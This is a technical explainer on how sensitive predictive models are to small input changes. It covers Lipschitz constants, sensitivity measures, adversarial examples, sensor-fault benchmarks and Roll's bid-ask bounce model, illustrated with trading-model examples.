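# Sensitivity of Model Output to Small Input Changes, and the Lipschitz Constant as a Robustness Target

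## What does it mean for a model to be sensitive to its input?

A predictive model turns a list of numbers into an output, such as a forecast, a score or a class. Its sensitivity is how much the output changes when those numbers change slightly. The numbers come from instruments, clocks and people, and the recorded values are rarely exact. The usual mathematical summary of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, and much machine-learning research is about keeping that ratio small.

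A trading model might have two inputs. The first, x₁, is a stock's return over the last second, divided by the typical size of such returns. The second, x₂, is the order imbalance, which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when buyers are waiting for more shares than sellers are offering. The model computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and signals "buy" if the score is above zero and "sell" if it is below. With x₁ = 0.20 and x₂ = −0.14, the score is 0.04, so the model signals "buy". With x₁ = 0.18 and x₂ = −0.15, the score is −0.06, so it signals "sell". The score falls by only 0.10, but the signal changes because the score crosses zero.

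Both inputs come from the limit order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. The bid is the highest price at which anyone in the book will buy, and the ask is the lowest at which anyone will sell. The difference between them is the spread, and their average is the mid-price. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example with a bid of 100.00 and an ask of 100.50, so the spread is 0.50 and the mid-price is 100.25. A market order is a request to trade immediately. It executes against the best waiting order on the other side, so in this example a buyer pays 100.50 and a seller receives 100.00. Successive trade prices can therefore alternate between the bid and the ask even when neither changes, which economists call bid-ask bounce.

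### Features and perturbations

A feature is one number in a model's input. The feature map turns raw data into features. For instance, *Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books* (2025) starts from snapshots of the order book at the exchange Bybit, taken every 100 milliseconds. Its feature map computes the previous mid-price, the order imbalance and other quantities, which go into standard models such as logistic regression. If the quantity waiting at the bid is Q_b and the quantity at the ask is Q_a, the imbalance is (Q_b − Q_a) / (Q_b + Q_a).

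A perturbation is the difference, whatever its cause, between the input a model receives and a reference input. The reference might be the input a perfect instrument would have recorded, or the original input in a test. In the example above, the perturbation is (−0.02, −0.01).

The feature map has its own sensitivity. Suppose 430 shares are waiting at the bid and 570 at the ask, so the imbalance is −0.14. Withdrawing nine shares from the bid moves it to −0.15. If the queues instead hold 43 and 57 shares, the imbalance is again −0.14, but the same withdrawal moves it to −0.25, about eleven times as far. A model whose output changes very little with its features can still be highly sensitive to the raw data if the feature map amplifies small events.

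Calling a perturbation small requires a norm, a rule that assigns it a size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), describes the usual norms. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.03. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squares, here about 0.022. The l-infinity norm is the largest single absolute change, here 0.02.

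With two features the three sizes are close, but the differences grow quickly with the number of features. If each of 100 features is off by 0.01, the l-infinity size is 0.01, the l2 size is 0.1 and the l1 size is 1. A statement that a model tolerates perturbations "up to 0.1" is meaningless unless it specifies the norm. The units matter too, because leaving the return in raw percentage points would have changed its coefficient and every distance.

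### Gradient and Jacobian

The partial derivative of an output with respect to one feature is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes. The gradient is the list of these rates for a single output. The gradient of the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ is (3, 4) at every input. A model with several outputs, such as separate scores for "buy", "hold" and "sell", has a Jacobian instead. This is a table with one row of partial derivatives for each output.

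We can predict the effect of a perturbation by multiplying each rate by the matching change and adding the results: 3 × (−0.02) + 4 × (−0.01) = −0.10. This prediction is exact for a linear score, but for a curved function it is approximately right only near the starting point, because the gradient changes from place to place. The gradient at one input describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood, so a guarantee about perturbations of a definite size requires more information.

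### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the inequality holds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for signal-processing engineers, describes it as the function's "worst-case gain". The two sides may use different norms, and the constant depends on both norms.

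The constant is global when the inequality holds for all inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs of inputs inside a stated region, for example all inputs within 0.05 of today's. It is never larger than the global constant and is often far smaller.

Three functions of a single number show the range of cases:

- The straight line f(x) = 3x has constant 3. Every pair of inputs gives exactly that ratio.
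- The absolute value f(x) = |x| has constant 1. Its kink at zero leaves it without a derivative there, but the outputs still never move further apart than the inputs.
- The step function, which is 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards, has no finite constant. Two inputs on either side of the step can be 0.001 apart, a ratio of 1,000, or 0.000001 apart, a ratio of a million.

The buy-or-sell signal is a step function of the score. Brau and colleagues point out that the output of any classifier that ever changes its answer is also a step function, since the class jumps at the boundary. Engineers who call a classifier Lipschitz mean that its scores are Lipschitz. A Lipschitz bound on the scores, combined with the gap between the top two scores, still gives a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the predicted class provably cannot change. Feature maps can also have steps. *On The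 Robustness-Resolution Tradeoff In Temporal Quantization Of Event Streams* (2026) shows that sorting events into hard time bins has no finite global Lipschitz constant with respect to shifts in their timestamps.

Checking every pair of inputs is impossible, but for a differentiable function we can use the gradient instead. In *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) prove that the Lipschitz constant of a single-output function on an open, convex region equals the largest gradient norm there. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The gradient must be measured in the dual norm, which is the largest output change that the gradient allows for a perturbation of size 1.

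Suppose a model's score has the constant gradient (3, 4). The dual norm of this gradient is the most the score can change under a perturbation of size 1. If size is measured in the l-infinity norm, both features can move by 1 at once, so the score can change by 3 + 4 = 7. In the l1 norm, the largest change is 4, which comes from moving only the second feature. In the l2 norm, the largest change is 5, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). These values are the gradient's l1, l-infinity and l2 norms, respectively, because l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other and l2 is its own dual. The model's Lipschitz constant is therefore 7, 4 or 5, depending on the norm used to measure its input.

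The proof shows first that the Lipschitz constant is at most the maximum gradient norm, then that it is at least that large. The change in f from x to y is the sum of the small changes along the straight line between them. Each small change is at most the dual norm of the gradient at that point times the length of the step, so the total is at most the maximum gradient norm times the distance from x to y. This argument requires a convex region so that the line stays where the maximum applies. For the lower bound, consider a point where the gradient norm is arbitrarily close to its maximum, and a tiny step from there in the direction that changes f the most. As the step shrinks, the ratio of output change to input change approaches the gradient norm at that point, so the constant cannot be smaller than the maximum.

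The result can fail if the region is not convex. Suppose the region consists of the intervals [0, 1] and [1.1, 2], and f is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The gradient is zero everywhere in the region, but the inputs 1 and 1.1 are 0.1 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 10.

Many neural networks have kinks because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend the result to such functions and to several outputs. At a kink, they replace the missing Jacobian with the set of Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all their averages. For the absolute value at zero, this set contains every slope from −1 to 1, and the largest in size is 1, which is the function's Lipschitz constant. They state the theorem for any open region, but the example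 with the gap shows that the region must also be convex. The extension does not cover the step function, because it assumes a finite Lipschitz constant. A step's slope is zero wherever it exists, so checking only gradients would find no sensitivity.

The order imbalance shows why the region matters. Its partial derivatives with respect to the two queue sizes grow without limit as both queues shrink towards zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all positive queue sizes. But where the queues together hold more than 1,000 shares, neither derivative exceeds 0.002 in absolute value, so within that region each share added or withdrawn changes the imbalance by at most 0.002.

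### Where perturbations come from

The inequality has no term for the cause of a perturbation, but the cause affects which perturbations actually turn up.

Random measurement noise varies from one observation to the next and tends to cancel out when averaged. Trade prices contain roughly this kind of noise because some trades occur at the bid and others at the ask.

Systematic error repeats, so collecting more data does not remove it. Timestamps on cryptocurrency exchanges are an example. *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (2026) reports that 32% of consecutive events on Bitfinex and Bitstamp have identical timestamps, against 5–8% in a Nasdaq data feed that records nanoseconds. The two crypto exchanges record time in whole milliseconds, so a feature such as "time since the previous event" is zero whenever consecutive events fall in the same millisecond.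 Not all of the 32% is error, since some orders arrive batched in a single message. A model fitted to rounded times will also have adapted to much of the rounding, and problems are more likely when the live clock differs from the one used for the training data.

Security researchers study deliberate manipulation of a model's input. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the prediction to one the attacker wants. For example, a trader can push the order imbalance in a chosen direction by posting large orders and cancelling them before they execute. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input found by searching for the one that changes the output most. Engineers also run this search on their own models to find out how much the output can change in the worst case.

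### Average case and worst case

Average-case sensitivity is the typical output change when perturbations are drawn at random from a stated distribution. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest change that any perturbation up to a stated size can cause. The Lipschitz constant is a worst-case quantity.

The gap between the worst-case and typical change in output widens with the number of features. For a linear score with d features, a perturbation of fixed l2 length has the most effect along the gradient, where it changes the score by the length of the gradient times the length of the perturbation. In a random direction, the effects of changing different features mostly cancel, and the typical change is smaller by a factor of √d. That factor is 1.4 for two features and 28 for 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. Market features are seldom perturbed in random directions,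 though. One bad trade price shifts every return and average computed from it, so the errors in those features are correlated.

Two groups brought the worst case to wide attention at about the same time. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013, showed that a few well-chosen changes to malicious PDF files could get them past a detector almost every time. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the predicted class, and the changes they found were barely visible.

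In their experiments on handwritten digits, one network misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. It misclassified all of them after the images were altered with chosen distortions averaging 0.062 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Random noise of almost the same size, 0.06, left the error at 2.2%. Even with noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, about half were still classified correctly.

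The distortions made for this network also worked on a second one trained on entirely different images. When enlarged to 0.1, they fooled the second network 43% of the time, while random noise of the same size caused errors 2.7% of the time. Both networks would have passed a test that used random noise.

Szegedy and colleagues already looked to the Lipschitz constant for an explanation. A network is a chain of layers, and if each layer can stretch a perturbation by at most some factor, the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of those factors, called the product bound. For a well-known image classifier of the time, they calculated bounds for eight layers, ranging from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 793,000.

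Brau and colleagues take such large bounds to explain why two nearly identical images can receive very different scores. Szegedy and colleagues were rightly more careful, because an upper bound of 793,000 allows very large changes in the output but does not show that any input produces them. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

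## How is output change under small perturbations measured?

The product bound of 793,000 limits how far a network's output could move. Engineers measure the actual change by perturbing the input or differentiating the model. The usual measures cover different perturbations and can give different results for which feature matters most.

A small made-up model shows the disagreement. Let x₁ be a stock's last return, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and x₂ the order imbalance. The score is

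f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂³.

The second term is an interaction, so the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. When the imbalance falls below about −0.79, a higher return lowers the score. At the current input, (0.6, −0.5), the score is 0.45.

### Gradients and finite differences

The partial derivatives are 1 + 2x₂³ for the return and 6x₁x₂² for the imbalance. At the current input they equal 0.75 and 0.90, so the imbalance ranks first by gradient.

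For a differentiable model, software can compute the whole gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the program. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, put the cost at no more than six evaluations of the model, however many features it has. When we can only run the model and read its output, we use finite differences instead. We raise one feature by a step h, leave the others alone, and compute

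[f(x with feature i raised by h) − f(x)] / h.

With d features this takes d + 1 evaluations.

The step h can be too large or too small. For the imbalance, whose true derivative is 0.90, a step of 0.1 gives 0.73 and a step of 0.01 gives 0.88. The error from curvature is roughly h/2 times the second derivative f″, so it shrinks with the step. Rounding error grows as the step shrinks, because if each output is off by up to e, their difference is off by up to 2e, which is then divided by h. If the model reports scores to four decimals, a step of 0.00001 changes the true score by 0.000009, but the reported score stays at 0.4500 and the estimated derivative is zero. The sum of the two errors is smallest at h = 2√(e/|f″|), which is about 0.007 here. Stepping both up and down and dividing the difference by 2h cancels most of the curvature error, giving 0.91 with h = 0.1, but it takes 2d evaluations.

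Even an exact gradient can fail to predict the effect of a larger change. At the input (0.6, 0), the derivative with respect to the imbalance is zero, but moving the imbalance to 0.5 raises the score from 0.60 to 0.75.

### Repeated random noise

Another approach is to add random noise to the input many times and record the outputs. The usual summaries are the mean absolute change in the output and the flip rate, which is the share of predictions that change class. Both require a noise distribution, which we should base on the measurement errors when we know them.

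For small noise we can predict the spread of the outputs. Let δ be the noise, with mean zero, and g the gradient at x. The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each feature's noise on its diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. To first order,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ gᵀδ,

where gᵀδ is the sum of each derivative times its error. This change has mean zero, so its variance is the mean of its square:

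Var[f(x + δ)] ≈ E[gᵀδδᵀg] = gᵀE[δδᵀ]g = gᵀΣg.

For two features with noise standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, this equals

g₁²σ₁² + g₂²σ₂² + 2ρg₁g₂σ₁σ₂.

Suppose the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 0.04, the noise in the imbalance has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two are uncorrelated. The return contributes 0.75² × 0.04² = 0.0009 to the variance of the score, and the imbalance contributes 0.90² × 0.02² = 0.000324. The return now ranks first, with 74% of the variance, because its errors are larger. The standard deviation of the score is 0.035. A correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 0.042 and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 0.026, so a test that perturbs each feature independently can underestimate or overestimate it.

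The flip rate also depends on the decision threshold. If the noise is normally distributed and the model signals "buy" above 0.40, the current score is about 1.4 standard deviations from the threshold, so roughly 8% of noisy inputs flip the signal. With a threshold of 0.20, almost none would, although the score is equally sensitive in both cases.

The number of evaluations needed depends on the desired precision, not the number of features. Rare failures take many evaluations to find. If 1,000 noisy inputs produce no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Random noise also seldom points in the few directions that change the output most, as with the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested.

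### Searching for the worst perturbation

To look for the small perturbations that change the output most, engineers maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over all δ whose norm is at most η, which keeps the perturbed input within a ball of radius η around x. A common method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that changes the output fastest and moves the input back to the edge of the ball if it has left.

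In an l-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around the current input, each feature can move by up to 0.4. A single full-size step along the signs of the gradient raises both features and gives a score of 0.998, a change of 0.55. A full-size step downwards changes the score by 0.54. A search that moves down in steps of 0.1 finds a larger change because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Once the imbalance reaches −0.8, the derivative for the return has turned negative, so the search begins to raise the return. It ends with a return of 1.0, an imbalance of −0.9 and a score of −0.458, a change of 0.91. Repeated steps upwards would have changed the score by only 0.55.

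The largest change a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. A damaging perturbation may exist even if the search finds none, because the search can get stuck. Dividing the change by the radius gives 0.91 / 0.4 ≈ 2.3, which is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole square of possible inputs, that constant is 9, reached where the imbalance is 1 and the return is 1 or −1. Luo and colleagues describe a related search that moves the input itself towards the largest gradient norm.

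Each step takes about as much computation as one gradient, and careful searches use many steps and several starting points. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts a probability distribution for each future value. They replaced the hard limit on the perturbation with a penalty on its size, tried different target forecasts and penalty weights, and kept the largest error among the perturbations that stayed within the limit. They measured each change relative to the value it altered, so that the same limit made sense for series with large and small values.

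For very small networks, a solver can determine exactly whether any perturbation in a given box changes the class assigned to an input. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, used the solver Marabou to do this for fault detectors for satellite reaction wheels. For each input, Marabou either proved that no such perturbation existed or returned one. The networks had one hidden layer of ten neurons, and Marabou could not handle the data processing that came before them.

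### Varying features over their whole range

The measures so far each start from a single input. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) distinguishes this local analysis from global analysis, which studies the model across its whole input range. Global methods assume a distribution for the features. In the running example, the two features are independent, and each is uniform between −1 and 1.

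Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed a way to find the important input features of a slow computer model with few evaluations. Each feature takes a few evenly spaced values. The method changes one feature at a time by a fixed, fairly large step and divides the output change by the step to get an "elementary effect". It repeats this from many starting points, then computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature's effects. A large standard deviation indicates curvature or interaction. Because the method reuses each output as the baseline for the next step, computing N effects for each of d features takes N(d + 1) evaluations.

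In the example, with four values per feature and a step of 4/3, the mean effect is 1 for the return and 0 for the imbalance, because the imbalance's positive and negative effects cancel. A later variant averages the absolute values of the effects, which gives 1.50 for the return and 1.04 for the imbalance. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009) warn in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* that the method can be inaccurate when the output rises and falls within a single step.

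Sobol' indices divide up the variance of the output. Sobol' (1990) proved in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* that a function can be split into a constant, a term for each feature alone, a term for each pair, and so on. Each term averages to zero over any of its own features, so when the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the total variance D.

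The first-order index of feature i is the share of variance that comes from its own term:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / D,

where E[f | xᵢ] is the average output when xᵢ is fixed and the other features vary. The total index Tᵢ adds every interaction that involves the feature. Equivalently,

Tᵢ = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2D),

where x′ is x with feature i drawn afresh.

In the example, the return's first-order term is x₁, with variance 1/3. The imbalance has no first-order term, because 2x₁x₂³ averages to zero over the return. The interaction has variance 4/21, so the total variance D is 11/21. The first-order indices are 0.64 for the return and 0 for the imbalance, and the total indices are 1.00 and 0.36. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would discard the imbalance, although its interaction with the return accounts for 36% of the variance.

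A small total index does justify fixing a feature. Sobol' (2001) restates an earlier theorem: if we fix the feature at a random value, then with probability at least one half, the mean squared error divided by D is less than three times the total index. Estimating total indices for all features takes N(d + 1) evaluations, and N often has to be in the thousands. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, were still looking for estimators that need fewer evaluations.

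Derivative-based measures average the squared derivative over the whole range:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²].

Sobol' and Kucherenko proved that for features uniform between 0 and 1,

Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π²D).

The proof uses the function u, the sum of all the terms that involve xᵢ. It has the same derivative with respect to xᵢ as f, and it averages to zero over xᵢ. A function of one variable with mean zero on [0, 1] can be large only if its slope is large somewhere. By a classical inequality, the integral of its square is at most 1/π² times the integral of its squared slope. Applying this to u as a function of xᵢ, averaging over the other features and dividing by D gives the result. If xᵢ has a range of length r, the right-hand side is multiplied by r².

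A feature with a small νᵢ must have little total influence, but one with a large νᵢ may have little or much. In the example, ν is 1.57 for the return and 2.40 for the imbalance, the reverse of their order by total index. This happens because the cube is nearly flat in the middle of the range and steep at the ends, and squaring the derivative gives the ends a lot of weight. The bounds these values give on the total indices are 1.22 and 1.86, which are useless because no index exceeds 1. Kucherenko and Song derive a second bound that gives less weight to derivatives near the ends of the range. This bound is 1.00 for the return and 0.65 for the imbalance, which matches their order by total index.

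*Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the inequality to many other distributions and also reported misranking in a test with 20 features. The feature with the largest total index, 0.19, ranked only fifth by mean squared derivative. Another had a total index of 0.165 and a bound of 7.98. The method worked better for ruling features out, giving bounds of at most 0.014 for four features with almost no influence.

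Kucherenko and Song used 210,000 evaluations for the derivatives and about as many, 220,000, for each run of the Sobol' indices. The total of 4.4 million for the Sobol' indices covers 20 runs, so comparing it with 210,000 overstates the saving. They attribute the real savings to derivative averages usually converging with fewer sampled points, and to computing all derivatives at once by the chain rule.

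The table gives the results for the example. The first three rows refer to the input (0.6, −0.5).

| Measure | Return | Imbalance | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative | 0.75 | 0.90 | Imbalance |
| Standard deviation of score from this feature's noise | 0.030 | 0.018 | Return |
| Largest change when only this feature moves, by up to 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | Imbalance |
| Morris, mean absolute effect | 1.50 | 1.04 | Return |
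| Sobol' first-order index | 0.64 | 0 | Return |
| Sobol' total index | 1.00 | 0.36 | Return |
| Mean squared derivative | 1.57 | 2.40 | Imbalance |

The noise row is the most relevant to measurement error, provided the noise distribution is realistic. A feature can explain most of a model's variance over its full range and still be recorded almost perfectly, so its share of the variance doesn't measure the effect of recording errors. The independence assumption is a further problem in markets, where one-second and five-second returns are computed from some of the same prices. Drawing a new value for one return while holding the other fixed creates inputs that could never occur.

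### Tree ensembles

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, which divides the input space into boxes, and it gives the same output everywhere inside a box. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted trees, adds or averages the outputs of many trees, which produces more and smaller boxes. The ensemble's gradient is zero inside every box and does not exist on the boundaries, where the output jumps.

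Suppose a tree predicts 0.05 when the imbalance is above −0.145 and −0.03 otherwise. At an imbalance of −0.14, the gradient is zero, and a downward step of 0.001 doesn't change the output. A downward step of 0.01 crosses the threshold and changes the output by 0.08, so the finite difference is 8. Starting from −0.1449, a downward step of 0.001 also crosses the threshold, and the finite difference is 80. Neither figure estimates a true slope, because the output jumps at the threshold. It is sensible to use a step as large as the actual measurement error and report the change in output without dividing by the step.

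Derivative-based measures fail for piecewise-constant models because every sampled derivative is zero. These zeros do not prove that the features have no influence, since the inequality linking derivatives to influence assumes a function without jumps. Random noise, Morris screening and Sobol' indices still work, because they only compare outputs at inputs some distance apart.

Gradient searches don't work here either, because the output is constant between thresholds, but the trees list every threshold at which it can change. If only one feature moves, testing one value in each interval between or beyond the thresholds finds the exact worst case. With five features and ten thresholds within reach for each, there are already 11⁵ combinations of intervals to test, about 161,000.

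### Time series

Many forecasting models take a window of past values as input features. Adding independent noise to every value is an easy test, but instruments also stop, drift and report late. If a series that alternates between 1 and −1 is recorded one step late, every value differs from the original by 2. An l-infinity ball around the original that is large enough to include the late series also includes a flat line at zero, so a limit on perturbation size cannot allow the delay without also allowing a loss of all information. After consulting specialists on the satellite, Longuet and colleagues tested linear trends, missing data and changes of amplitude as well as random noise.

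Yoon and colleagues define robustness more generally. They pair each transformation of the input with the change it should cause in the forecast, and call a forecaster robust if transforming the input gives nearly the same result as applying the matching change to the original forecast. Additive noise should leave the forecast unchanged. A new observation should shift the forecast by one time step, so that Tuesday's forecast for Thursday resembles Monday's. Because the forecasts are probability distributions, the definition compares them by Wasserstein distance, the average gap between their matching quantiles. If the input change is below η, this distance must stay below ε at every future time.

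The test for this second kind of robustness appended one new observation, multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 10, to series such as exchange rates and road traffic. DeepAR's forecasts stayed consistent when the factor was close to 1 and diverged more as it moved away from 1. Training on noisy data made the forecasts more consistent. However, a model should revise its forecast after a real shock, so high consistency can also mean that it responds too little to new data.

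*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider set of faults on hourly data from air-quality monitors, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and 862 road sensors. Its benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, corrupts the 96 hours of history a model receives but not the values it must forecast. It applies one of eight faults at a time, with a severity drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

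| Fault | Effect at severity 1 |
|---|---|
| Drift | Offset of 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Amplitude reduced to a quarter |
| Noise | Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | One reading per channel off by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Half the window resampled by a factor of 5 |
| Time compression | Half the window resampled by a factor of 0.1, last value repeated |
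| Stuck sensor | Reading frozen for the whole window |
| Missing data | Gap of half the window in every channel |

Missing data affects every channel, while the other faults affect at most half of the eligible ones. The score for a fault is the mean squared error on corrupted inputs divided by the error on clean inputs, so a score of 1 means the fault doesn't change the error. A model's overall score is its highest score for any of the eight faults.

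On the road data, the transformer network PatchTST had the lowest clean error, 0.453, compared with 0.575 for the convolutional network ModernTCN. Under their worst faults, PatchTST's error rose by a factor of 1.68 to 0.759 and ModernTCN's by a factor of 1.27 to 0.728, so ModernTCN was slightly more accurate. A low ratio of faulted to clean error doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts under faults. On the electrical transformer data, a recurrent network had the best ratio, 1.06, but its clean error was so high that its error under faults was 0.707, compared with 0.548 for the simple linear model DLinear.

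Random noise did the most harm on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where the models forecast a single quantity. On the other two datasets, where they forecast every channel, stuck sensors and missing data generally did more harm, so a noise test alone would have missed the worst fault. Training against searched perturbations reduced the worst ratio on the two single-quantity datasets but raised it on the road data.

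Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and the choice of settings for PatchTST on the air-quality data with three random seeds. The clean errors were all between 0.330 and 0.338, so they did not predict the one large failure among the worst ratios, which were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The model with the ratio of 3.46 was highly sensitive to spikes, while the other two did worst under noise.

Windmann and colleagues chose the severity levels as common settings for comparison and did not estimate how often each fault occurs in practice. None of the data comes from a market. A trading firm could use the same design but would have to replace the faults with errors measured in its own price and time records.

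## How does bid-ask bounce become an input perturbation?

Trades take place at the ask or the bid, so a recorded trade price lies slightly above or below the efficient price, the price the stock would have without trading frictions. Any feature computed from trade prices contains some of this error. If the reference input is the features computed from the efficient price, the perturbation is the features the model receives minus that reference. Nobody observes the efficient price, but a simple model of trading gives the size and pattern of the perturbation.

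### Roll's model

Roll (1984), in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread*, looked for a way to estimate the spread from trade prices alone, because data on quotes were costly to collect. Let xₜ be the logarithm of the efficient price at trade t, and s the spread as a fraction of the price. Let qₜ be +1 if a buyer started the trade and −1 if a seller did. The logarithm of the trade price is then

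yₜ = xₜ + (s/2)qₜ,

and the return from one trade to the next is

rₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + (s/2)(qₜ − qₜ₋₁).

The last term is the perturbation, eₜ. It is zero if both trades were on the same side, s if the price went from the bid to the ask, and −s if it went from the ask to the bid. If buys and sells are equally likely and independent, these cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so eₜ has mean zero and variance s²/4 + s²/4 = s²/2.

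Successive errors both depend on the trade at time t, with opposite signs:

eₜ = (s/2)(qₜ − qₜ₋₁), eₜ₊₁ = (s/2)(qₜ₊₁ − qₜ).

When we multiply them, the products of different trades average to zero. Only −qₜ² remains, which is always −1, so the covariance of successive errors is −s²/4. Errors further apart have no trade in common and are uncorrelated. Changes in the efficient price are unpredictable and add nothing to the covariance, so it is also the covariance of successive returns. Solving for the spread gives

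s = 2√(−Cov(rₜ, rₜ₊₁)).

Without any news, returns would have an autocovariance of −s²/4 and a variance of s²/2, so their autocorrelation would be −1/2. Roll noted that real autocorrelations are much closer to zero because news adds to the variance but not to the autocovariance.

A hypothetical stock has a spread of 2 basis points (bp, hundredths of a percent), an annual volatility of 20%, and one trade at the end of every second. A year has 252 trading days of 23,400 seconds each. The variance of an unpredictable price grows in proportion to time, so the volatility over one second is 20% / √(252 × 23,400), or about 0.82 bp. The standard deviation of the bounce is 2/√2 = 1.41 bp. A one-second return therefore has a variance of 0.68 + 2 = 2.68 bp², and 75% of it comes from the bounce. Over five minutes, the volatility of the efficient price is 14.3 bp, but the bounce is still 1.41 bp because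 it depends only on the first and last trades. It then accounts for about 1% of the variance.

### The assumptions

Roll's formula requires the efficient price to be unpredictable, the direction of a trade to be unrelated to news, and buys and sells to arrive in random order. The spread can vary, and Roll showed that s² in the formula is then the average squared spread.

The assumption that trade direction is random is doubtful, because large investors split their orders and buys tend to follow buys. Suppose the directions of successive trades have correlation φ, and that this correlation decays geometrically as trades get further apart. The noise variance becomes (s²/2)(1 − φ) and the first autocovariance becomes −(s²/4)(1 − φ)². If φ is 0.5, a true spread of 2 bp produces an autocovariance of −0.25 bp², and Roll's formula then gives a spread of only 1 bp. The errors in non-neighbouring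 returns also become correlated.

If some traders have private information, a purchase also raises the quotes permanently, and the next price falls back by less than the full spread. *Measuring market liquidity* (2011), a survey, therefore treats Roll's spread estimate as a measure of order-processing costs alone. *Testing if the market microstructure noise is fully explained* (2017) replaces the constant spread with the one quoted at each trade. This change left little noise unexplained for most stocks in the main French index.

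*Efficient estimation of bid–ask spreads from open, high, low, and close prices* (Ardia, Guidotti and Kroencke, 2024) keeps the assumptions that efficient returns and bounces are uncorrelated over time and with each other. It drops the requirement that buys and sells are equally likely, and later authors' assumptions that volatility is constant and trading is continuous.

The sampling interval should not affect the estimated spread, since the covariance is −s²/4 at any interval. Roll tested this on stocks from the New York and American exchanges from 1963 to 1982. The average estimated spread was 0.298% with daily returns and 1.74% with weekly returns. He suspected that either market inefficiency or short-lived changes in expected returns caused the difference.

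Sampling error is a further problem with daily data. In the example, the daily autocovariance from bounce is −1 bp², but a year of daily returns estimates it with a standard error of about 1,000 bp². The estimate is therefore almost as likely to be positive as negative, and the formula can't be used when the estimate is positive. Ardia and colleagues note that positive estimates occur in about half of cases with a year of daily closing prices. One day of one-second returns would give a standard error of about 0.02 bp² if the model held. It is better to estimate bounce from individual trades than from daily prices.

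### The size of the perturbation

A model usually receives a window of n returns, so the perturbation is a list of n errors. The perturbation is largest when every trade is on the opposite side from the one before. Each error is then s or −s, and the l2 size of the perturbation is s√n. Trades alternate this way with probability 1/2ⁿ. The root-mean-square size is s√(n/2), which is smaller by a factor of √2 for any n. For 60 one-second returns, the largest perturbation is 15.5 bp and the root-mean-square one is 11.0 bp, while the efficient returns in the same window have a root-mean-square size of 6.4 bp.

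If a model's Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is L, bounce can change its output by at most L·s√n. How close the actual change comes to this limit depends on the model, because the errors in a window are constrained. Their sum is (s/2)(qₙ − q₀), whose magnitude never exceeds s.

Suppose one linear model adds up 60 returns and another adds them with alternating signs. Both have a gradient of length √60, and therefore a Lipschitz constant of 7.7, and the bound on the output change is 120 bp. Trades that alternate between the bid and the ask change the alternating sum by exactly this amount, but the plain sum can change by at most 2 bp, so its bound is sixty times too large.

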